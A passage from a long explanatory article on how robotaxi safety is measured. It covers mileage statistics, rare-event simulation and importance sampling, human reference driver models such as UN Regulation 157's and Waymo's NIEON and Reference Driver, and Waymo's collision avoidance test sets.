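The sum also leaves out any emergency nobody has thought of. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there may be a huge number of rare events, each unlikely but together too common to ignore. He compares the problem to estimating a lottery's payouts from a million tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize with odds of 1 in 292 million. If 100 kinds of emergency each arose once in a billion miles, a car would meet one every 10 million miles on average. If a robotaxi failed in all of them and half the failures were fatal, they would cause 5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Zoox's 3 million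 miles would probably include none of these emergencies.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They also calculated the mileage for fleets that do have crashes.

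| To show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

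A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Distinguishing 101 injuries per 100 million miles from 100.1, the two totals in the scooter example, would require about 76 billion miles by the formula behind the last row.

Higher confidence requires more test driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) derives the required distance by multiplying the average distance between accidents by 2.99 for 95% confidence and by 9.21 for 99.99%. It estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, so 99.99% confidence requires 2.3 billion kilometres without a death.

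Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving give Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. At the rates Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would average about six reported crashes, two reported injuries and 0.03 deaths over that distance. Zoox can use those miles to check its collision prediction, especially if it counts minor collisions, but they provide only a weak test of its injury prediction and almost no test of its fatality prediction.

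Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million that looked impossible for a test fleet ten years earlier. It also reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark. A large reduction takes far fewer miles to establish than a small one. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a fleet had halved the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles, compared with 11 billion for a 20% reduction.

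But those miles come from many versions of the software. Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. That seems too strict for a small correction, but nobody can tell from the mileage alone whether a change had only small effects. Even a record as long as Waymo's would contain only two or three emergencies of a kind that arises once in 100 million miles. If the car had avoided a collision in all three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of failing in such an emergency would still be 63%.

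A company can also combine mileage with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a Bayesian method in which the required mileage depends on how confident an assessor already is that the developers met an engineering goal. In a simplified version, the fleet has either met a goal of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles or has a rate of 2 deaths per 100 million. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the fleet met the goal needs about 155 million miles without a death to become 95% confident, while one who starts out 90% confident needs about 39 million. Three million miles without a death would raise the second assessor's confidence only to 90.5%, so almost all the confidence in a small fleet has to come from engineering evidence.

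### Searching simulations for failures

Simulation lets a developer create emergencies without waiting for them. Zoox uses optimisation software to search for the conditions in which a simulated collision is most likely, then tests variations of the worst cases. In the scooter example, the software might vary where the child falls, how fast the car is going and whether a parked van blocks the view. The search does not depend on how often these conditions occur, so it can find a one-in-a-billion crash as easily as a common one.

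However, someone first has to decide what the software may vary. If the simulated pedestrians can walk and run but not fall, the search will never find the fall. The simulator also has to reproduce the weakness that causes the failure, which is difficult when the weakness is in perception. Zoox therefore stages some scenes on closed courses, including ones that are hard to simulate accurately.

A list of failures contains no probabilities. Zoox adds them afterwards by weighting the results by how often its fleet encounters each situation, which brings back the problem of emergencies the fleet has never faced. It also replays real drives through new software and uses machine learning to pick out rare and dangerous moments. These moments have the advantage of being real, but the fleet must have recorded them.

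Searches also find collisions that could not happen. Hommes told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that a simulator may suddenly create a pedestrian next to the car, and that sorting out such cases takes a lot of work. Zoox now uses AI to help. But a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly. An engineer deciding which collisions to discard has to judge whether each one is realistic, which means informally estimating its exposure. A mistake could remove a genuine emergency before it is given any weight.

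### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Importance sampling keeps the connection to probability. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent than in real traffic, and the analyst then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Each crash counts as

(probability in ordinary traffic) / (probability in the altered traffic)

Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it can in one of 100,000 ordinary runs. An analyst changes the simulation so that this happens in one run out of 10, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 altered runs produce 20 crashes, the estimated crash probability is 20/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 2 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce one crash.

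In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of a California motorway. They trained models of human drivers on recordings of real traffic there. Their software then repeatedly adjusted the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles to make dangerous encounters more likely. It learned to box in the test car and to speed up the cars behind it by about 20%.

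The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the rarest events, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with 20 per million and a standard error of 14.1 from the same number of ordinary runs. The new method was more precise, but its standard error was still almost half the estimate.

An emergency that arises once in 100 million miles is roughly a thousand times rarer than that, so estimating its frequency to within 10% would take about 8 billion ordinary runs of the same length. Cutting the number of runs 20-fold would still leave 400 million, though the method's advantage may grow as events become rarer.

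The correction also requires knowing how often each event happens in ordinary traffic. If the traffic model makes hard braking ten times too rare, the estimated probability of these crashes will be ten times too low, however many runs the analyst adds. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is only as meaningful as the traffic model behind it, but add that an inaccurate model can still help to find dangerous situations. Importance sampling can't estimate the frequency of an event that is missing from the traffic data, so it is most useful when the individual events in an emergency are well known and only their combination is rare.

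### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the same shortage of data affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust its internal numbers. If only one example in a million carries useful information about an emergency, the rest mainly add noise to the estimate. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, setting the contribution of the uninformative examples to zero reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 10^r, where r is the "rarity" (6 for one in a million).

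The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. Existing techniques for training on unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed 1,000,000 to 1.

Their own method trains the simulated traffic around the car to behave dangerously and learns only from safety-critical moments, so it needs a way to recognise those moments beforehand. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that the network must learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Zoox tracks near misses as a separate safety measure. Near misses are more common than crashes, but using them to predict crashes requires assuming that the two have similar causes.

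Importance sampling is hard to apply to complicated scenes. According to the 2022 version, the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests of this kind use short scenes with few road users. A motorway with six cars is manageable, but robotaxis work on busy streets, where cyclists, delivery vans, low sun and a falling child add many more variables.

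Liu and Feng suggest two other approaches. One is to use AI models with broader knowledge, which might reason about events missing from their driving data. The other is to use roadside sensors or more defensive driving, which might make emergencies less frequent. However, roadside sensors can add delay, and a car that meets fewer emergencies provides less evidence of how it handles them.

### A similar blind spot in planner benchmarks

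Researchers often score a driving model by the average distance between its planned trajectory and the path the recorded vehicle took. Unlike CIF, which measures expected harm, this score measures resemblance to one drive. It has a similar blind spot, though, because the small part of the data that determines whether anyone gets hurt may barely affect the average.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out, and the recorded driver swerves 1.5 metres and carries on. A planned path straight into the pedestrian is never more than about 1.5 metres from the recorded one. A path that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops after 10 metres, but its average distance from the recorded path over five seconds is about 16 metres. The metric therefore gives the path that hits the pedestrian a better score than the path that brakes.

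In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual driving segments, with scenes such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. To measure how rare such scenes are, they automatically filtered 6.4 million miles of driving logs down to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. If the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, that is about one 20-second segment every 430 miles. These scenes are far more common than the emergencies that CIF misses.

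For part of the WOD-E2E dataset, trained raters scored three possible trajectories per scene from 0 to 10 for safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. A model scores well if its trajectory is close to one the raters scored highly. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a test in which a simulator drove the car along the rated trajectories while other road users reacted. The best trajectory by the simulator's measures, which included collisions and leaving the road, was the one the raters scored highest 82% of the time and the one closest to the recorded path 51% of the time.

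The test used simulated outcomes, and Waymo designed both the scoring method and the comparison. Still, the gap is large, and the swerve example shows why we would expect one.

Expert ratings fix the problem within a scene, but the benchmark still averages over scenes. If a new version of a model drops from 10 to 4, the lowest possible score, in one of the 1,505 test scenes, its average falls by only 0.004. By comparison, two of the published models differ by 0.062 (7.717 and 7.779). A developer who looked only at the average would not notice the failure.

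### Koopman's criticism of averages

Koopman objects to companies treating a dangerous mistake as unimportant because the situation was rare. He argues that possible severity matters more than frequency, and that a mistake that could have killed someone is a safety problem even if nobody was hurt. "Getting lucky doesn't scale," he writes. A good average can therefore hide an unacceptable individual failure.

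After reports that Waymo vehicles had passed stopped school buses in Austin, the company said that none of the events had involved a collision and that it was confident it performed better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data refute the claim of better performance. Whoever is right, a robotaxi that illegally passes a bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash rate. A fleet could do this regularly and still have a very low crash rate until one of its vehicles hit a child.

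The strongest reply is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, RAND argued in 2017 that a 10% safety improvement over human drivers could justify earlier deployment if the systems kept improving. At the 2013 death toll of 32,719, a 10% reduction across all American driving would save about 3,300 lives a year. If the average death rate already includes deaths from rare failures, keeping such vehicles off the road because of one such failure would cause more deaths than it prevented.

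That reply works better for a measured average than for a predicted one. Waymo's record over hundreds of millions of miles includes whatever rare failures occurred along the way, while Zoox's fatality estimate covers only the situations its engineers listed and relies on the exposure they assigned to each. But even a measured average describes past conditions. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing help at once, a situation that a fleet's earlier miles may not reflect.

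Koopman accepts that no company will find every edge case, and that people also meet situations they have never seen. He asks whether companies can find enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. This is hard to measure because his definition of an edge case covers every mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect. In practice, the disagreement is over whether a good average is enough or a vehicle must also meet minimum standards in particular situations. Zoox sides with Koopman in favor of minimum standards, at least in its framework, which adds requirements that a good CIF figure can't override.

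His preferred safeguard, help from remote staff, would not work in a sudden emergency. By his own estimate, a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and when a child falls in front of a car, there are only one or two seconds to react.

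## Behavioural models: which human driver sets the pass mark

For rare emergencies, Zoox requires its vehicle to do at least as well in simulation as a "nominal" human driver, a term that its framework doesn't define. Engineers use "nominal" both for behaviour without faults and for typical behaviour, which includes sometimes looking at a phone.

Whether a car passes can depend on whether it is compared with an average driver or an attentive one. Suppose a child runs into the road, and an attentive driver would always avoid the child, but 10% of drivers are looking elsewhere and hit the child. A car that hits the child 8% of the time does better than the average driver but worse than an attentive one.

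| Human driver | Where the standard appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Crash statistics, including the benchmark for Zoox's CIF figure | Everyone on the road, including distracted, tired and drunk drivers |
| Nominal | Zoox's framework | Undefined |
| Competent and careful | United Nations rules and British law | A legal standard with no single reaction time |
| Always attentive | Waymo's NIEON model | A driver who is never distracted, sleepy or drunk, and who does not exist |

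To run the comparison, a developer needs a human reference driver, a program that takes the car's place in a simulated conflict and responds as a particular kind of person would. Its designers decide when the driver notices the danger, how long the driver takes to respond, and how hard the driver brakes or steers. Each decision changes which collisions count as avoidable.

### Two drivers for motorway cut-ins

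*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To work out what is preventable, an assessor can simulate a competent and careful driver in the same situation. The regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance, without ranking them. It gives all the numerical values for both models, which can brake but not steer.

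One of the situations is a cut-in, where a slower car moves in front from the next lane. In the first model, the driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. Once the car moves further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared, after 0.6 seconds.

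Suppose the automated car is travelling at 16 metres per second and the other car at 10, so the gap closes at 6 metres per second. The other car starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. It leaves the wandering zone after 0.375 seconds, and the driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after that. By then the gap has shrunk by 9.15 metres, and it shrinks by another 4.06 metres before the two speeds match. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was more than 13.2 metres when the other car began to move sideways. If the gap was smaller, the model classes the collision as unpreventable.

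The second model, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates. The driver checks whether the other car's sideways movement will bring it into their path before they have passed it. If so, they respond after 0.75 seconds, and the braking depends on two danger scores between 0 and 1:

braking = 4 + 2 × CFS if CFS is above 0, and otherwise 4 × PFS

The proactive score, PFS, rises when the gap is uncomfortably short, and the critical score, CFS, rises when a collision is close. In the example, CFS is 0 when the gap is at least 9 metres and reaches 1 at 7.5 metres, where the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared. This driver brakes more gently than the first one but starts much earlier, and can avoid a collision from a starting gap of about 9 metres.

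The regulation's main text also has a fixed rule for cut-ins. When the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed. This is the time needed by a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The table applies all these standards to the example, with cars 1.8 metres wide in lanes 3.5 metres wide.

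| Standard | Braking starts after | Smallest starting gap that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.5 s | 13.2 m |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 s | 12.0 m |
| First model, reacting half a second sooner | 1.0 s | 10.2 m |
| Second model | 0.75 s | About 9 m |

If the gap is 11 metres, a system that crashes fails against the second model, whose driver would have avoided the collision, but the same crash counts as unpreventable under the first. That doesn't completely excuse the system, because the regulation also requires it to avoid any collision it safely can, and sets the expectation that automated systems will prevent some collisions a human could not.

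### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Neither model had been tested on real emergencies until *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both on recorded near-crashes. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. The researchers selected 38 abrupt cut-ins in which the volunteer braked and avoided a crash. They removed the volunteer's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and then let each model control the car. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

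| | Volunteers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the volunteers | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first model didn't brake in four events, none of which led to a crash, so its timing figures cover the other 34. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model represents neither a competent nor a careful driver. They attribute its three crashes to its fixed response time, since the other car was moving sideways fairly fast in all three.

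In the earlier example, if the other car drifts across at 0.5 metres per second, the first driver brakes 1.5 seconds before it enters their path. If it cuts across at 1.5 metres per second, the first driver brakes almost 0.3 seconds after it enters. A real driver would probably notice the faster movement and respond sooner.

The second model has the opposite weakness. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. This could make the test unfairly hard. If the reference driver has already slowed for another car's harmless wobble, it may avoid a sudden cut-in a second later that no ordinary careful driver could.

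In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) had already tested both models on drone footage of ordinary motorway traffic. They also found that the second model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. They defend the models as tools for sorting emergencies into preventable and unpreventable ones, not for driving a car through uneventful traffic. That answers the complaint that the second model would be annoying to ride with, but not the point about the cut-in that follows a wobble, because the early braking then changes how the model sorts an emergency.

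The three crashes are weaker evidence against the first model than they may seem. A near-crash is an event in which the driver avoided a collision, and only three of the researchers' initial 685 cut-ins were crashes. If we choose events because one driver escaped, a second driver of equal skill will tend to do worse in them. This choice also favours volunteers who happened to react quickly that day. The researchers counted a volunteer as responding once the car's deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared, which can happen when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator. Some of the half-second delay may therefore be the time between lifting the foot and pressing the brake.

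Other features of the sample could push the result either way. Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and young drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly. On the other hand, the researchers left out events that involved distraction or in which the driver steered. Still, the criticism of the fixed response time doesn't depend on the sample, because the model's rules set the same response time for a sudden swerve as for a slow drift.

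The simulated traffic matters as well as the driver model. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares how the regulation's models perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events. The cut-in in the example is simplified because its sideways speed is constant. A real driver may drift towards the line, hesitate and then swerve. The second model would respond to the drift, while the first might wait for the swerve.

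### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Olleja and colleagues suggest that regulators look at a Waymo model in which response time depends on the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* introduces the model as NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

Laboratory studies usually measure reaction time from a clear signal, such as a brake light. On a road there may be no such signal. When a pedestrian walks towards the kerb, for example, it isn't obvious whether to measure from the moment they come into view, reach the kerb or step off it. In NIEON, reaction time starts when the driver is surprised, meaning that events depart from what the driver expected. A driver who expects the pedestrian to stop is surprised when they keep walking.

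The time from surprise to response depends on how quickly the situation develops. A driver reacts quickly when the car ahead brakes hard, because the evidence of danger is strong at once, and takes longer when it slows gradually. According to Waymo, a fixed reaction time is too long for sudden emergencies and too short for gradual ones. The first Regulation 157 model's reaction time is too long for fast cut-ins.

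Waymo based the timing model on data from naturalistic driving studies, which record people driving in ordinary traffic, but doesn't name the studies in its announcement. It then added a model of the evasive manoeuvre, so the simulated driver can brake, swerve or do both.

The NIEON model represents a driver who always looks at the road ahead and is never sleepy or intoxicated. Waymo describes this as an ideal that no human driver meets, and reports that its vehicles outperformed the model in simulated crashes. But the definition covers attention and fitness to drive, not skill, so a novice who watches the road carefully could meet it, at least for the length of one conflict.

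The comparison also begins only once a conflict has started. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that the NIEON reference driver inherits the tested system's behaviour up to that point. This separates skill at avoiding collisions from skill at staying out of conflicts, which helps explain why a car did well or badly. But it also means that the reference driver inherits any mistake the car has already made.

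If the car in the earlier example of the pedestrian and the parked vans were travelling at 16 metres per second instead of 13, a driver who braked after one second could no longer stop in time and would hit the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second. The NIEON model would have to start at the car's speed, so the model and the car would both crash, and the car might pass. A careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the vans. A developer who uses NIEON therefore needs a separate test of how the car behaves before a conflict starts.

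### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). NIEON mainly models when a driver responds, while the Reference Driver also models how the driver chooses a manoeuvre and changes it as the situation develops. It is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026).

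Active inference is a theory from neuroscience whose main idea is that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and wants to stay in lane, keep up their speed and not hit anything. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line, a collision becomes likely, so the driver looks for a plan that leads back to normal driving.

The program turns this into a repeated calculation. It first estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large it looks and how fast its image is growing, as a person would. At twice the distance, the image of an approaching car grows a quarter as fast, and the simulated driver can't detect growth below a threshold. The program then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that follow the rules of the road, until the other vehicle starts to break them.

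Next it checks how well the current plan fits those possible paths. A plan scores badly if it leads to a collision, leaves the lane, loses speed or needs harsh braking. The program adds up these bad scores over time as accumulated surprise. The driver keeps to the current plan until the total passes a threshold, then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Moving from the accelerator to the brake takes the driver another 0.2 seconds, because people use one foot for both pedals.

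In one run, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front one braked hard.

| Time after the front car braked | Simulated driver behind |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | Detects the braking |
| 1.2 s | Surprise reaches the threshold, and the driver decides to brake |
| 1.4 s | Finishes changing pedals, and the car begins to slow |

This driver's reaction time of 1.4 seconds results from the distance, the threshold and the pedal change, so it would be different in another situation. An automated car has no pedal change, so at 13 metres per second it can start braking 2.6 metres earlier than this driver.

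### How human is it?

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two and kept the same settings for the third.

| Conflict | Human data | What matched | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Combined results of earlier braking studies, and recordings of real driving | Slower responses at longer gaps, harder braking in urgent cases | The model crashed only at gaps of half a second, which the human data don't cover |
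| Oncoming car crosses the centre line | 21 or 22 drivers for each of three versions, in a simulator in Leeds | Which way drivers swerved, and the version in which most crashed | In one version, the model steered at least half a second later |
| Car turns into the driver's lane without giving way | 26 drivers for each of two versions, in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | Median response times, mostly to within 0.2 seconds | Slightly fewer crashes than the human drivers in the harder version |

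The third comparison is the most persuasive, because the researchers had not tuned the model to it. In the harder version, about a tenth of the human drivers crashed without visibly responding, perhaps because they were distracted. The model doesn't include distraction, which may explain why it crashed a little less often than they did.

The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. Without the accumulation of surprise, the simulated driver responded much too quickly. When they removed uncertainty about the other vehicle's path, it avoided every collision with the oncoming and turning cars, which people did not. That was partly luck, because an early swerve could have caused a crash if the oncoming driver had turned back into the correct lane.

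These tests support the model as a description of human drivers, but they also show how much a pass mark based on it would depend on its settings. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car conflict, most of the human drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A robotaxi that crashed in 60% of runs would do better than the first version of the model but worse than the second. The researchers chose the lower number of plans because people can't consider many options under pressure. That makes sense in a study of human behaviour, but a regulator might prefer a more demanding standard.

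Waymo calls the Reference Driver "careful and competent", which is a stronger claim than calling it humanlike. As far as the paper describes them, the people in the two simulator studies were ordinary participants, not chosen for care or skill. The model reproduces their typical failures, including assuming for too long that the other driver will follow the rules. It is more attentive than the average driver because it is never distracted, but the paper doesn't show that it is more careful than an ordinary attentive driver.

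All three conflicts involved a single other vehicle, which did not react to the driver. None involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or anything like a child falling off a scooter. The researchers also programmed the relevant rules of the road separately for each conflict. Schumann and colleagues expect the model to extend to other situations because other research supports its components, but they leave this for future work.

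Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo, which uses the model to judge its own vehicles. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check the model, publish comparisons and see how changing the settings moves the pass mark. They can't check Zoox's nominal driver this way. Schumann and colleagues mention two other models that can revise a manoeuvre midway, one from BMW and one from the company cogniBIT. They add that BMW has published tests of only a few collision-avoidance cases and that cogniBIT hasn't explained in detail how its model works.

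### What the law asks for

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving, which cover far more than motorway lane-keeping. The new UN regulation is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the January draft, which also required the vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risk, so outperforming a human driver would not be enough by itself.

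The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries adopted the same text under two agreements. The older one allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks, so a lenient reference driver accepted by one authority could affect road safety in other countries. The United States, where Zoox operates, voted for the rules under the newer agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

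Regulation 157 defines two driver models numerically, but the new rules leave the choice to manufacturers. The UN's draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers must explain how they define and apply it, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a set of required behaviours or both, and the guidance does not rank any approach above the others.

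Letting manufacturers choose the driver model is defensible, because fixing one model in law would have made the first Regulation 157 driver's slow response to fast cut-ins the standard for every kind of road, and models have improved quickly since then. But manufacturers can choose a driver that suits their vehicle, and assessors need enough expertise to notice when they do.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. These two aims roughly match Zoox's use of both a human comparison and a crash estimate.

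Careful driving involves more than last-second reactions. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulated tests for concentrating on collision avoidance, and propose a framework for judging driving behaviour more broadly. The car that passed the parked vans too fast could lose marks in such a test, even if no reference driver could have stopped from the same speed.

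Under the new UN rules, two manufacturers could in principle submit the same 11-metre cut-in as evidence. One could show that its car avoids the collision, and the other that its car crashes but its chosen model of a human driver does too. The approval authority would then have to decide whether that model represents a competent and careful driver.

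## Simulated emergencies scored against a human driver

One simulated conflict shows little about a car's safety, because the car may do well by luck or because its developers tuned the software for that conflict. Developers therefore run thousands of conflicts and combine the results. In a human-matched test set, the car passes only if it does at least as well as a human reference driver. Zoox and Waymo both use such a set to decide whether to release new software, and Waymo has explained its method in far more detail.

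Waymo outlined its Collision Avoidance Testing programme in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes it in full. The programme covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light, and that require the car to brake or swerve urgently. It compares the car's performance with that of NIEON, Waymo's model of a human driver who is always attentive.

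### Where the conflicts come from

Waymo's engineers list road users, manoeuvres, starting positions and road features, and combine them into possible conflicts. They remove combinations that the service will not meet, such as conflicts at roundabouts in an area without any. They also remove combinations that cannot lead to a collision, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then add complications such as a parked van blocking the view, a steep hill or low sun.

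Waymo uses crash records to check that its list of simulated emergencies includes every known type of crash. Police reports contain little about the seconds before impact, so Waymo also takes realistic speeds and accelerations from dashcam recordings and studies of ordinary drivers.

Engineers can use driving logs to find what is different about a new city. Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Conflicts were too rare in these logs to be useful, so the engineers looked for conditions that might lead to them. Crowds, for instance, were about 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. Waymo added simulated conflicts in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck, or a scooter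 rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk.

Waymo stages most of the conflicts on a closed track. The crew first rehearses with only one road user moving at a time, and marks a line that the others must not cross. The car's sensors record the scene, and engineers change the other road user's position or speed in the recording until the conflict becomes urgent, so nobody has to run in front of a moving car. Mannequins replace people in the more dangerous scenes, and fully simulated scenes cover high speeds and things the track lacks, such as light rail trains. Waymo says it can run new software through thousands of these conflicts within hours.

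A conflict is of little use for the comparison if the reference driver always avoids the collision or never can. To check that a group of conflicts is informative, Waymo makes the reference driver respond slightly faster or slower and tests whether the collision rate changes by more than chance. Suppose the reference driver collides in 20% of a group's conflicts and a slower version collides in 25%. The test statistic for n conflicts is

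z = (0.25 − 0.20)/√(0.20 × 0.80/n)

With 370 conflicts, z is 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the engineers can distinguish the two drivers. With only 50, z is 0.9, and they would need to collect more conflicts.

### Scoring and the pass rule

The set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 conflicts, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo counts two outcomes. A collision is any contact with another road user, unless the car is standing still or the contact involves only its rear. A serious-injury event is a contact, including a rear-only one, in which the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

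The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and counts only the reference driver's best result. This gives the reference driver an advantage over any real person, who would have to choose one. Waymo also gives the reference driver a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the test harder to pass in those cases.

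Kusano and colleagues divide the conflicts into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver. The same rule applies to two totals, one for all vehicles and one for all pedestrians and cyclists. The table shows how the rule could work for collisions in one group, with invented numbers.

| Other vehicle's movement | Conflicts | Reference driver's collisions | Car's collisions |
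|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left across the car's path | 200 | 40 | 24 |
| Turns right across the car's path | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Drives straight across | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Whole group | 400 | 70 | 64 |

The car passes, although it collides two and a half times as often as the reference driver when the other vehicle turns right. If the engineers had instead collected 100 left-turn and 200 right-turn conflicts, the same collision rates would give 60 collisions for the reference driver and 77 for the car, so the car would fail.

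Waymo does not weight the conflicts by how often they happen on the road, so a rare emergency counts as much as a common one, but the result also depends on how many conflicts of each kind the engineers collected.

Chance can also affect a close result. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the collision score mostly varied by no more than 1.5% of the conflicts in a group. In a group of 400, that is six collisions, which equals the car's entire margin in the table. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's system met both criteria, but they do not publish scores for each group, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of the results were.

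*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the self-driving company Nuro, simulates each conflict with a range of human reaction times, which makes the human driver's score less dependent on any one chosen time. In the paper's example, a car meets a cyclist who has crossed the stop line at a junction. The driver has a 20% chance of a collision that causes injury, a 30% chance of one that causes only damage and a 50% chance of avoiding the cyclist, so the conflict counts as half a collision. On more than 300 reconstructed crashes and near-crashes, the predicted total was within 1% of the actual number of collisions. Nuro's employees, who did the study, report that the company's software had 62% less collision risk than the modelled drivers.

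### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

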